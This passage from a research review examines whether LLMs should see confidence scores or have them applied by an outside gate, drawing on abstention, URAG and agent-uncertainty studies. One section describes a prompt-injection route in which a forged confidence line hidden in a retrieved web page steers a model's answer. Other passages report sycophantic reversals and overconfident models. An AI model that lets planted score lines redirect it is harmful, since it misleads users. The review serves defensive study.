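At a threshold of 0.5, the gate was clearly better and came out ahead on every checkpoint. At 0.75, the difference could easily be chance. At 0.9, the gate was slightly ahead, but regrading about three replies per checkpoint in the model's favour would erase the lead.

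The gate did better at 0.5 because it delivered many more answers when the rule allowed more risk, while the model delivered 7% to 9% whatever the rule. The gate probably didn't choose better answers. When Moon used P(True) to pick as many answers as the model had delivered, the picks were only 2 to 4 points more accurate, which is within the margin of error. A perfect selector, which delivered every correct answer and no wrong ones, would have had a utility of about 0.47 at every threshold. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on a score that better separates correct answers from wrong ones.

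The gate also depends heavily on calibrating P(True). Without calibration, utility at a threshold of 0.75 was −0.4. A few hundred marked answers may be enough for calibration. In a separate test on the final OLMo 3 at 0.75, the gate did slightly worse than declining every question when Moon calibrated it on 100 answers, and slightly better with 200.

The marked answers used to calibrate the gate have to come from questions similar to those it will be used on. The gate in the table used marked answers from the same set of questions it was tested on, though never an answer's own mark. When Moon calibrated the gate on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at 0.75, it delivered 29% of the answers and its utility fell below zero, about 0.28 below that of the models' own decisions with the extra line. A score that corresponded to a 75% chance of being right on trivia questions presumably corresponded to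 a lower chance on PopQA's obscure subjects. When calibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the gate was too cautious but still beat the models' decisions by 0.21 at 0.5.

### Training the threshold into the model

Training might work where prompting doesn't. Moon trained the final OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions to match the gate's decisions to answer or decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model was erratic at thresholds absent from the training, answering 17% of questions at 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5.

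A second version, trained at four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and it made inconsistent decisions on only 0.1% of them. But when the prompt included the line asking for a reply of a few words, it answered 93% at 0.75 instead of 5%. The model had learned to follow the threshold only in prompts much like its training prompts.

These were small training runs, and other results are more favourable. In a single run, the two-threshold method gave Qwen2.5-7B a utility of 0.09 at a threshold of 0.75, which wasn't used in training. Moon also notes that Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each penalty, and these models beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. That approach may be practical for an operator with one fixed threshold, but an operator serving many customers with different thresholds would need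 many models.

### Penalties and rewards on larger models

Moon's main results come from models that are small by current standards. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, RiskEval, on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt stated that a right answer earned one point, "ABSTAIN" earned none, and a wrong answer lost a set number of points, up to 100. It also asked for the model's confidence. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

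Abstention and stated confidence both stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Adding an instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the correct threshold to the confidence each model had stated. They report utility divided by one plus the penalty, which keeps large penalties from dominating the average. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, applying the threshold outside the model raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

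These gains are less impressive than they look. Even with the outside threshold, all ten models scored below 0, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was far too high. Gemini-3-Flash's stated confidence averaged 0.89, with a calibration error of 0.50. The results on GPQA's science questions are better evidence for a gate. Averaged over all penalties, the outside threshold raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.25 to 0.32 and Gemini-3-Flash's from 0.37 to 0.39, and both models had already done better than declining everything.

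Zong, Li and colleagues (*I-CALM*, 2026) varied the reward for declining as well as the penalty. They gave GPT-5 mini the 14,267 questions in PopQA and told it that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one −1. If "I don't know" earns $g$ points and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model should answer when $p - (1-p) > g$, which means $p > (1+g)/2$.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Probability an answer needs | Coverage |
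|---|---|---|
| None announced | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

Telling GPT-5 mini that it would earn a small reward for declining to answer lowered coverage by 16 points, and quadrupling the reward lowered it by only 4 more. The size of the penalty for wrong answers mattered even less. With the reward at 0.4, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made the model answer only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of wrong answers it held back went from 48.1% to 47.4%. Zong and colleagues could measure this because they asked for a best guess after each refusal.

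A prompt can still help a model choose which questions to decline. The full I-CALM prompt combines the payoffs with a request for the model's confidence and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Zong and colleagues compared it with an outside program that ranked answers by the model's stated confidence and delivered as many as the prompted model did. The table gives the share of delivered answers that were wrong.

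| Model | Coverage | Model decides, I-CALM prompt | Outside threshold on verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

Applying the threshold outside the model worked better for GPT-5 mini, while letting the model decide worked better for Llama-3-8B. Verbal confidence is often a weak score, so a gate that used a better score might have done well on all three models. But the results are evidence against the claim that a program always chooses better than the model.

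But the prompt gives the operator much less control over coverage. Zong and colleagues took the coverage that the I-CALM prompt produced and set the outside threshold to match it. A simpler prompt, which just gave the model the option of saying "I don't know", left coverage at 70% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 29% for GPT-5 mini and 0.2% for Llama-3-8B, figures an operator would have had trouble predicting.

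Asking the model for a confidence value also changed its decisions. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and its refusals became less selective. The value was the model's own estimate and came after the answer in the reply, so this result isn't evidence about showing a model the gate's score.

### How far this carries to frontier models

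Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models from early 2026 the threshold on SimpleQA questions, and the models abstained more as it rose. By contrast, none of Moon's small models abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75 on a related set of questions. The frontier models still abstained far too little, as their utilities show.

| Model | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
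| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all four models did better than declining everything would have, and at 0.75 Gemini 3 Pro did almost as well as declining everything. At 0.9 all four did much worse. Under the utility formula, a value of −1.01 at that threshold means that at most 80% of the answers given were right, although the rule was to answer only when more than 90% sure. Moon notes that Kumaran and colleagues (2026) also found that large models abstained more as a stated threshold rose, but not at the points the threshold required.

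Kalai and colleagues also added an outside check to the frontier models while keeping the scoring rule in the prompts. A program obtained two answers to each question from the same model, asked the model whether they were consistent, and delivered the first only if they were. The check raised the scores of all four models at every threshold above zero. At a threshold of 0.5, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. An operator can therefore state the rule and use a gate together.

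A single good result doesn't show that a model follows the threshold. With the rule alone at 0.75, OLMo 2 32B had a utility of 0.33, slightly above the 0.30 from Moon's gate with the same model. But it declined fewer questions at 0.9 than at 0.5. How readily it declined seems not to have depended on the threshold, and happened to suit 0.75.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4, and newer models may follow thresholds more closely. An operator can run a first check without marked answers by asking a model the same few hundred questions twice, telling it a threshold of 0.5 in one run and 0.9 in the other. If the model doesn't abstain more often at 0.9, or if it often answers questions at 0.9 that it declined at 0.5, the threshold is better applied in a gate outside the model. A model that passes could still be declining the wrong questions, and checking for that requires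 marked answers.

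## Showing a model its own confidence: the URAG experiments

In Moon's experiments, a model shown a probability beside its own answer could only give that answer or abstain. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) showed a model its own confidence values and let it answer again, so the values could change its answer.

URAG is a benchmark for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the model's input. It has 4,108 multiple-choice test questions from eight datasets, which cover health claims, scientific claims, claims made in conversation, general knowledge, news summaries, olympiad maths and two programming tasks.

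The eight retrieval methods differ in how they find and use documents. Naive RAG puts the ten best matches in the prompt. Fusion searches with several rewordings of the question, HyDE searches with a passage the model makes up, and RAPTOR searches a tree of summaries. Self-RAG decides whether to search. REPLUG runs the model once per document and averages the probabilities, and RAT writes its reasoning and revises it using the documents. These seven used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FiD used a smaller T5 model and did little better than guessing.

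### What the model saw

On the first pass, the program reads the model's probability for each option. In the "self-aware" test, it lists these values in the prompt, tells the model that they were its confidence in its previous answer, and asks the question again. In the "wrong-aware" test, it first swaps the highest value with a lower one. The question, options and documents stay the same.

Suppose the first pass gives A 0.70, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05. The true list shows those numbers, and a false list might show A at 0.15 and B at 0.70. A list gives the model more information than a single confidence score would. "Estimated confidence: 0.55" doesn't favor any other answer, but the false list presents B as the model's first choice.

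The true list could have given the model little new information, because the same model had produced it from the same text. The case for visible scores is strongest when the score contains information missing from the model's input, so URAG is a weak test of that case.

Nguyen and colleagues measured uncertainty by the size of a conformal prediction set, the options that remain after a program rules out the unlikely ones. The program uses calibration questions to find a cutoff at which the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.12, A and B remain in the example above, so the set size is two. (The published sizes are averages of the sizes from this rule and a second one, which adds up the probabilities starting from the highest.) If two sets of probabilities both produce prediction sets that contain the right option 90% of the time, the one that leaves fewer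 options is more informative.

### True scores and false scores

The table gives unweighted averages over the eight datasets, calculated from the published results for each.

| Method | Accuracy, no scores | Accuracy, true scores | Accuracy, false scores | Set size, no scores | Set size, true scores | Set size, false scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 62.9% | 61.8% | 58.0% | 2.42 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
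| Fusion | 63.0% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 2.41 | 2.83 | 2.53 |
| HyDE | 62.5% | 62.4% | 56.9% | 2.42 | 2.94 | 2.54 |
| RAPTOR | 61.9% | 61.5% | 58.0% | 2.44 | 2.85 | 2.58 |
| Self-RAG | 60.9% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 2.51 | 2.89 | 2.60 |
| REPLUG | 61.5% | 61.8% | 58.0% | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.28 |
| RAT | 56.1% | 45.1% | 44.8% | 2.79 | 3.08 | 2.98 |
| FiD | 31.3% | 31.1% | 30.9% | 3.61 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| No documents | 46.4% | 47.4% | 44.6% | 2.89 | 3.07 | 2.36 |

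True scores changed accuracy by about one point or less for every method except RAT. Nguyen and colleagues contradict themselves on how the scores affected uncertainty. In the text they report a rise on most datasets, but in a figure caption they report a fall for most methods, particularly on maths and on the general-knowledge dataset, CRAG. The detailed results support the text. With naive RAG, the average set grew from 3.54 options to 3.74 on maths and from 2.29 to 2.91 on CRAG. For most methods the sets grew on six of the eight datasets, all but health claims and one of the programming tasks.

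The other programming task, matching a description to a code change, accounts for a third to a half of the average increase and has only 82 test questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But coverage stayed close to 90%, so the larger sets did not contain the right option more often. Showing the model the true scores left its accuracy about the same and made its probabilities less informative. A gate would probably have had a worse score to work with if it used the probabilities from after the scores were shown instead of before.

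Compared with showing no scores, showing false scores lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points for the Llama-based methods other than RAT. Comparing false scores with true ones is a cleaner test, because only the numbers differ. Naive RAG was 3.8 points less accurate with false scores than with true ones, a net loss of about 160 correct answers out of 4,108, which is too large to attribute to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that misleading scores made the model less certain. This is true for most methods, but misleading scores increased set size only about a third as much as true scores did. The added uncertainty therefore can't come mainly from the scores being false.

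RAT's accuracy fell by about 11 points whether the scores were true or false. That suggests the extra text in the prompt caused the drop regardless of the numbers, perhaps by interfering with how RAT revises its reasoning. The study didn't test this explanation with a prompt that had the same wording but no numbers. On scientific claims, RAT's accuracy fell from 65% to 44%, about what Llama scored with no documents.

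Displaying confidence barely changed REPLUG's set sizes, but false scores cut its accuracy by 3.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues still describe REPLUG as largely unaffected by displayed confidence.

The small sets under false scores, in the last row of the table, are misleading because they contained the right option only 60% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset. Coverage should stay near 90% if the calibration and test questions get the same treatment, so the cutoffs may have come from prompts without the false scores.

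### How often the false numbers changed the answer

After a swap, the model's first answer never has the highest displayed value. A model that always picked the option with the highest value could therefore be right only on questions it had first answered wrong. With naive RAG, that would limit accuracy to about 38% at most. Actual accuracy was 58%, so the model usually didn't pick the option with the highest value.

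A rough calculation gives the share of questions on which it did. Let $a$ be the accuracy with true scores, $f$ the share of questions on which the model follows the swap, and $q$ the share of wrong first answers for which the swap happens to put the top value on the right option. If the model follows swaps equally often after right and wrong first answers, then

$$\text{accuracy lost} = f\,\bigl[a - (1-a)\,q\bigr].$$

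With $a$ at 0.618 and a loss of 0.038, $f$ is about 6% if $q$ is 0 and 16% if $q$ is 1. The estimate is imprecise because the published results are net figures, without separate counts of right answers that became wrong and wrong answers that became right.

Replacing true scores with false ones did much more harm on some kinds of question than on others. Averaged over the six Llama-based methods other than RAT, it lowered accuracy by about 8 points on code changes and on maths and by 6 on CRAG, but not at all on scientific claims or news summaries. These results don't fit well with the idea that false scores matter most where the documents don't settle the question. Naive RAG's documents raised accuracy on code changes from 21% to 76%, but they don't seem to have protected the model from false scores. With them, the model lost about 6% of the answers it had got right with true scores, the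 same share as without documents.

The methods share one model and, presumably, often the same documents, so they aren't independent replications. In the false-score test, RAPTOR and naive RAG had the same accuracy, to the percentage point, on all eight datasets.

### Displays with other wording

A model may also ignore a displayed number. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 500 grade-school maths questions, showed it a confidence value, and then asked for its confidence. When Cataneo displayed 25% and ordered the model to report that value, it did. When Cataneo simply asked how confident it was, the average reply was 65%, and the replies had almost no correlation with the displayed values (0.04). Repeating a number on command shows little, and Cataneo didn't test whether the display changed any answers. But the contrast suggests that the effect of a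 visible score depends heavily on the wording around it, so an operator can't safely assume that a result from someone else's prompt will hold for their own.

URAG's questions had no option to decline, so the experiments can't show whether a displayed score changes abstention. Moon's results suggest that a displayed score can change it, because the OLMo 3 checkpoints put 89% to 98% of the weight on the displayed probability and the rest on their own P(True). Confident wording can also reduce abstention. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), placing a confident earlier reply in the conversation cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 6.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss when the evidence was neutral. A high displayed score on a wrong answer could plausibly do the same.

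### False scores as an injection risk

Nguyen and colleagues compare the false-score test to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants text in a model's input to change what it does. The comparison is reasonable, since the false numbers changed answers without altering any facts. However, the researchers put the numbers in the prompt's instructions. An attacker would probably have to hide them in a retrieved web page, as a line such as "confidence in option B: 0.95", and URAG doesn't show how well that would work.

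Showing the model real scores could make such an attack easier, because the model would have been told to take lines of that form seriously. If the operator hides the scores, a web page can still contain a forged one, but the gate reads its score from the program's memory, which the forged line doesn't overwrite.

A program can cause the same failure by accident if it shuffles the answer options between passes without shuffling their scores to match, which produces something close to URAG's false-score prompt. If the score were hidden from the model, that bug could make the gate deliver or withhold the wrong answers, but it wouldn't change what the model wrote.

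### A direct comparison of hidden and visible scores

URAG does not test the same confidence values in a gate outside the model. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that tests both showing a score to a model and using that same score only in a gate, with or without random numbers as a control.

The closest test is RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues. On very hard questions with high penalties, the outside threshold beat the models' own decisions for all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69 on the normalised utility scale. The models' decisions matched what their stated confidence implied only 12% to 62% of the time. But each model wrote its own confidence score, so the score was visible in both cases, and the result doesn't show whether the score should be hidden.

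Other studies compare different scores. Moon's display used invented probabilities while the gate used P(True), and Zong and colleagues collected both verbal confidence and token probabilities from GPT-4o mini. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists some systems that compare confidence with a threshold to decide whether to use tools, and others that return a verifier's calibrated signal to the agent.

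A direct comparison would start with one set of first answers and one score for each, and then treat the same questions in five ways:

| Treatment | What the model reads next | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Nothing | The starting accuracy |
| Second attempt | The same prompt without a number | The effect of trying again |
| Shuffled score | A score taken from another question | The steering effect of seeing a number |
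| Real score | The score of its own answer | What the score's information adds |
| Hidden score | No score; the gate chooses which answers to check | The value of the same information outside the model |

Shuffling the scores is better than drawing numbers at random, because the model sees the same mix of high and low scores as it does with the real ones. The hidden and visible treatments also need equal resources. If a model that sees its scores runs a search on 250 of 1,000 questions, the gate should also run 250 searches, on the lowest-scoring answers. Otherwise the comparison might only show that more searching helps. If declining is allowed, both treatments should deliver answers to the same share of questions.

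Such an experiment doesn't have to be large. If two treatments differ in whether the answer is right on a share $d$ of the questions, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

With $d$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 2 points, that is about 2,000 questions, half the size of URAG's test sets. URAG's first pass already produced the probabilities a gate would use, so a basic version of the hidden treatment, which withholds the lowest-scoring answers, would need no more model calls.

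## Agents that carry confidence estimates in their context

The models in the URAG experiments answered one question at a time, so a displayed score could affect only one answer. An agent may take fifty actions on a single task, and a doubt from step 3 can still matter at step 30. If a program reads the agent's confidence and then discards it, the agent may later treat an early guess as a fact, which is a reason to leave confidence estimates in the context. Three studies from 2026 tested versions of this idea, with mixed results.

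### Writing doubts into the history

At each step, an agent's prompt contains its history, a record of what it has observed and done. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose history also records how confident it was in each action, and why.

At every step the model writes an action, a confidence from 0 to 1 and an explanation of its doubts. If the confidence reaches a threshold, 0.85 by default, a program carries out the action. Otherwise the program holds the action back and starts a reflection, in which it shows the model its own confidence and explanation and asks for a better response that addresses the doubts. It makes three such requests in parallel and lets the model revise each reply up to three times. It then adds up the confidence for each proposed action and picks the action with the highest total. If two replies propose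 searching the shelf with a confidence of 0.8 each, and the third proposes the side table with 0.9, the agent goes to the shelf. The program adds the chosen action, confidence and explanation to the history, which the model reads at every later step.

One example comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household explored through text. The agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp, but the bowl was on a desk and the lamp was somewhere else. An ordinary agent spent all 50 of its steps at the desk, picking the bowl up and putting it down again. The new agent also started by looking around the desk. At its fourth step it proposed to look again, with a confidence of 0.80, and explained that it couldn't see the lamp. The program held the action back, and the agent decided to search a shelf instead. It completed the task in ten actions.

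### Memory and reflection tested separately

Zhang and colleagues tested each part alone on 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The task counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Keeps past confidence | Reflects when unsure | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | 63.6% (89 tasks) | 29.3% (41 tasks) |
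| Memory only | Yes | No | 65.7% (92) | 31.4% (44) |
| Reflection only | No | Yes | 72.9% (102) | 38.6% (54) |
| Both | Yes | Yes | 74.3% (104) | 42.9% (60) |

Most of the gain came from reflection. Memory alone added three tasks on each benchmark, and this gain may not be due to memory, because the published baseline prompt doesn't ask for a confidence. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, because both agents write their confidence and only one keeps it. Keeping it added two tasks on ALFWorld and six on WebShop, which could be chance.

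Even a larger gain wouldn't show that the confidence score helped, because the history also kept the explanation. A note that the lamp isn't on the desk gives the agent information about the task, much as the reply to an external check would. Zhang and colleagues define a version that keeps only the score, but these results come from the version that keeps both.

Some of the benefit of reflection probably comes from having several attempts. Another agent in the study sampled six actions at every step and took the most common one, with no information about its uncertainty in its context. It completed 69.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and 37.1% of the WebShop tasks, which is about five fewer ALFWorld tasks and two fewer WebShop tasks than the agent with reflection only.

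Unlike the URAG experiments, this study counted both gains and losses. On ALFWorld, the agent with both parts completed 20 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed five that the baseline completed. In one loss, the agent had found the right pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly below the threshold. When the program prompted it to reconsider, it raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, walked away and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses partly to sycophancy, because the model can treat a request to reflect as a sign that its first idea was wrong. The request contained no new evidence about the pen, so the agent's change of course was a steering effect.

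Reflection also makes the confidence score less reliable. The model's stated confidence rose in more than 90% of reflections at every threshold tested, partly because the program makes the model revise until the score is high enough, which favours high scores whether or not the action has improved. The rise was often larger on tasks the agent went on to fail. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", in which the agent starts out unsure, invents a plausible justification and becomes confident in a bad plan. At later steps, the agent's history then contains a high score for an action that began as a doubtful one.

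### The same agent with and without its past confidence

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested memory without reflection by comparing two agents that wrote a confidence and an explanation at every step. The only difference was that one agent's history kept them and the other's left them out. Matsnev ran both agents with five models on five benchmarks, with 100 tasks for each combination: ALFWorld, WebShop, a set of simulated websites called REAL, and versions of ALFWorld and WebShop altered so that half of the requests lacked a detail.

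The average success rate was 28.6% without past confidence in the history and 27.8% with it. Each average covers 25 combinations, or 2,500 tasks, so its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{2500}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the 0.8-point gap. The result therefore doesn't establish that keeping the confidence did harm, or that it did good. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but the published figures are averages. Some of the percentages also imply fewer than 100 tasks in a combination, which would make the true error slightly larger.

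A single combination can shift an average by as much as the gap between the two. On REAL, the model GLM-4.7 completed none of the tasks without past confidence and 22.4% with it, which adds 0.9 points to the average with past confidence. Without that combination, the gap would be about 1.8 points in favour of leaving confidence out.

The results also differ between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each model's average success rate over the five benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

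| Model | Without past confidence | With past confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 41% |
| GLM-4.7 | 36% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19% | 17% |

Only GPT-5.1 did better with its past confidence estimates in its context. Each difference has a standard error of up to 3 points, so none is conclusive on its own.

The quality of the scores followed a similar but clearer pattern. On ALFWorld, the AUROC of the last confidence score for predicting success averaged 0.85 over the five models when the history left out past scores, and 0.73 when it kept them. Keeping them raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.95 for GPT-5.1 but lowered it for the other four models. In URAG, a small model's probabilities also became less informative after it saw its own scores. An operator who wants to use an agent's stated confidence in a gate should therefore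 check whether keeping old scores in the history makes the new ones worse.

Past confidence did seem to help agents notice incomplete requests. On the two altered benchmarks, agents could ask for clarification, and Matsnev used F1 to score their decisions about when to ask. A third agent, described below, beat the agent without past confidence by about 0.28 and the agent with it by about 0.21, so the agent with past confidence scored roughly 0.07 higher than the one without it.

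The gain is modest, and both scores are low. An agent that always asked for clarification would have an F1 of 0.67, because half of the requests were incomplete, while the two agents averaged 0.28 and 0.36. Most of the improvement was on ALFWorld, where the share of tasks on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask rose from 58% to 63%. On WebShop that share fell from 32% to 29%, although F1 rose slightly.

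### Capability dilution

At each step, the third agent writes a second number that rates how incomplete the user's request seems, and it must ask for clarification when that number is 0.5 or more. Its F1 was much better, at 0.57, but its average success rate was the lowest of the three, at 27.0%.

Matsnev attributes the decline from 28.6% to 27.0% to "capability dilution", the idea that a model has a limited amount of reasoning for each step, so each estimate the prompt requires leaves less for the task. In runs where the third agent failed and the first succeeded, Matsnev often found a long discussion of whether the request was complete, followed by a brief justification for the action.

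The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The drop from 27.8% to 27.0% is also within the margin of error. With GPT-5.1, the success rate on REAL fell from 32.1% for the first agent to 19.2% for the third, which fits the explanation, but with DeepSeek-v3.2-exp it rose from 1.9% to 13.0%.

If capability dilution is real, it comes mainly from making the acting model write its own scores. Deleting the scores afterwards wouldn't prevent it, because the model would already have put effort into producing them. A gate that uses token probabilities, or gets its score from a separate model call, leaves the acting model free to work on the task.

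### Long runs and low scores

A score for a whole run can look informative merely because failed runs are long. Matsnev multiplied together the confidence scores for each run's steps. On ALFWorld, with GPT-5.1, the product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the agent. Replacing every confidence score with a random number between 0 and 1 gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using one divided by the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99.

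A product of confidence scores shrinks with every step, so ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35 and fifty to 0.005. An agent that fails an ALFWorld task tends to continue until it runs out of steps, so its product is low even if it was confident. This effect was weaker on WebShop and small on REAL. Matsnev defines the combined score as a geometric mean, which would remove most of the effect, but the calibration errors published for the random numbers fit a plain product.

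*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found the same problem with Qwen2.5-7B. The position of a step in the run and the length of the model's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 on ALFWorld and 0.80 on WebShop. Before training, the model's stated confidence did no better than chance (0.52 and 0.46). Hathidara then trained the model with a reward for matching its confidence at each step to the final outcome, and the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.68 and 0.85. It was still 0.63 and 0.81 after a correction for position and length, so the training had added information beyond those two measures.

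In both ALFWorld studies, the agent's prompt already states how many steps it has taken, so seeing a score that mostly reflects the length of the run would tell it little. When Hathidara trained the model on live tasks, it learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A gate could use the trained score to pass hard tasks to a person before the agent starts. An agent that saw the score would learn that the task was hard, but not which of its actions to change.

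### Planning around explicit probabilities

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave an agent the cost of each action and probabilities that a program had estimated separately. The agent then had to decide when more information was worth the cost of getting it.

They began with a toy problem in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can name a box and end the game, or check a box first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount. Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount is 0.2. Naming the second box at once earns 0.68 on average. If the agent checks it first, it earns 0.2 when the prize is there. When it isn't, the third box has a probability of 0.28/0.32, or 0.875, and naming it earns 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.175. The average is

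$$0.68 \times 0.2 + 0.32 \times 0.175 = 0.192,$$

so the agent should guess straight away.

Qwen3-8B followed the best plan in 94 of 100 games when the prompt gave the probabilities and in 23 when it didn't. With the probabilities but no written reasoning, it followed the best plan in 20, so the probabilities helped only when the model wrote out its reasoning.

In a second experiment, the same model could answer a factual question from PopQA directly or search for a document first. Searching multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. Ding and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence that it could answer without searching. They calibrated this value on other questions, which cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029, and put the calibrated value in the prompt. The calibrated value is similar to a confidence gate's score that the model can see, except that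 it concerns an answer the model hasn't written yet.

The third experiment used data files whose format the agent didn't know. To answer a question about a file, the agent had to know which characters the file used to separate columns and mark quotations, and whether to skip the first row. It could test each of these features, with a penalty for each test, or run its code to see whether it worked. File names contained clues, such as "tsv" for columns separated by tabs. A small separate model learned to estimate the probability of each option from these clues, and picked the right one 67% of the time.

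| Task | Agent | Average reward without estimates | With estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Prompted | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| File reading | Prompted | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| File reading | Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The gains are between 3% and 5%. The gain on factual questions could be due to chance, since each average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.011, though a question-by-question comparison might be more precise. With the confidence estimate, the model searched more often when the penalty for searching was low and less often when it was high. Without the estimate, the model mostly answered if it could produce a plausible name and searched otherwise.

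In the file task, reinforcement learning alone taught the agent to test before running code, whatever the penalties for each. With the estimates, the trained agent sometimes ran its code first when the penalty for doing so was low. Its reward was significantly higher, by 0.022 when the penalty for a run was half that for a test and by 0.012 when the two were equal. The reward did not differ significantly when the penalty for a run was two or four times that for a test.

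The estimates in the file task also describe the file rather than the agent's own answer, so they are not confidence scores in the usual sense. A 90% chance that a file uses tabs, for example, is evidence about the file, based on what the small model learned from other files. Of the three experiments, only the one on factual questions shows the agent something like a gate's score, and its gain is not established.

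### The same estimates in a program

Agents with confidence estimates did better than agents without them, but the two groups had different information. Putting the estimates in the prompt would be justified only if the agent beat a program that applies a fixed rule to the same estimates.

Ding and colleagues ran this comparison on the toy problem, and the program scored higher, with an average of 0.649 against 0.625 for the model that saw the probabilities.

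For factual questions, the rule is a single line. With $p$ for the probability of answering correctly without a search, $p_s$ for the probability after one and $\gamma$ for the discount, the program should search when

$$\gamma \, p_s \ge p.$$

The paper reports how often each agent's choice agreed with this rule, but not the reward the rule would have earned. The model was right on 22.6% of questions when it never searched and 57.8% when it always did. A program that used only these two averages would search whenever the discount was above 0.39 and would earn about 0.26, which is a rough lower bound on the rule's reward. A program that also used the calibrated confidence for each question should do better, but the published figures don't show whether it would earn more than 0.293. RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, did include such a comparison.

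The file task needs a longer rule. Suppose that each of the three features has a 67% chance of being what the program expects, so that all three are right with probability 0.30, and that each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. If a run of the code also multiplies it by 0.8, testing everything first earns $0.8^4$, or 0.41. Running the code first, and testing everything only if it fails, earns

$$0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.70 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.47.$$

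If a run carries the same penalty as four tests, the same calculation gives 0.21 for testing first and 0.18 for running first. The best plan depends on both the probabilities and the penalties, but a short program can compute it.

Ding and colleagues tested two fixed policies. One ran code first, using the estimates to choose the format, and the other tested all three features first. The trained agent with estimates was significantly better than the code-first policy only when a run counted as much as four tests, and at that ratio it did no better than testing first. A program that tested first at the highest ratio and ran code first at the others would therefore have had no significant disadvantage at any ratio. It would still have trailed the agent by an average of 0.0085, and choosing the switching point after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favor. A program that recalculated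 the best plan for each file might match or beat the agent, but the study doesn't include one.

A program also applies its rule every time, whereas an agent may not act on the number it has just written. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that fabricated evidence about unpredictable events moved agents' decisions by 48 points but their stated probabilities by only 3. However, those probabilities ranked the outcomes worse than chance, so a program would have been applying its rule to a poor score.

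### When an agent needs to see the estimate

A program can replace the agent's judgement only where someone can list the possible actions and assign a value to each. This is easy for one optional search and manageable for three features of a file. In a household or on a website, no one can list in advance all the ways to respond to a 60% chance that the lamp is in another room. The agent therefore has to see the estimate, because no other part of the system can use it to make a plan.

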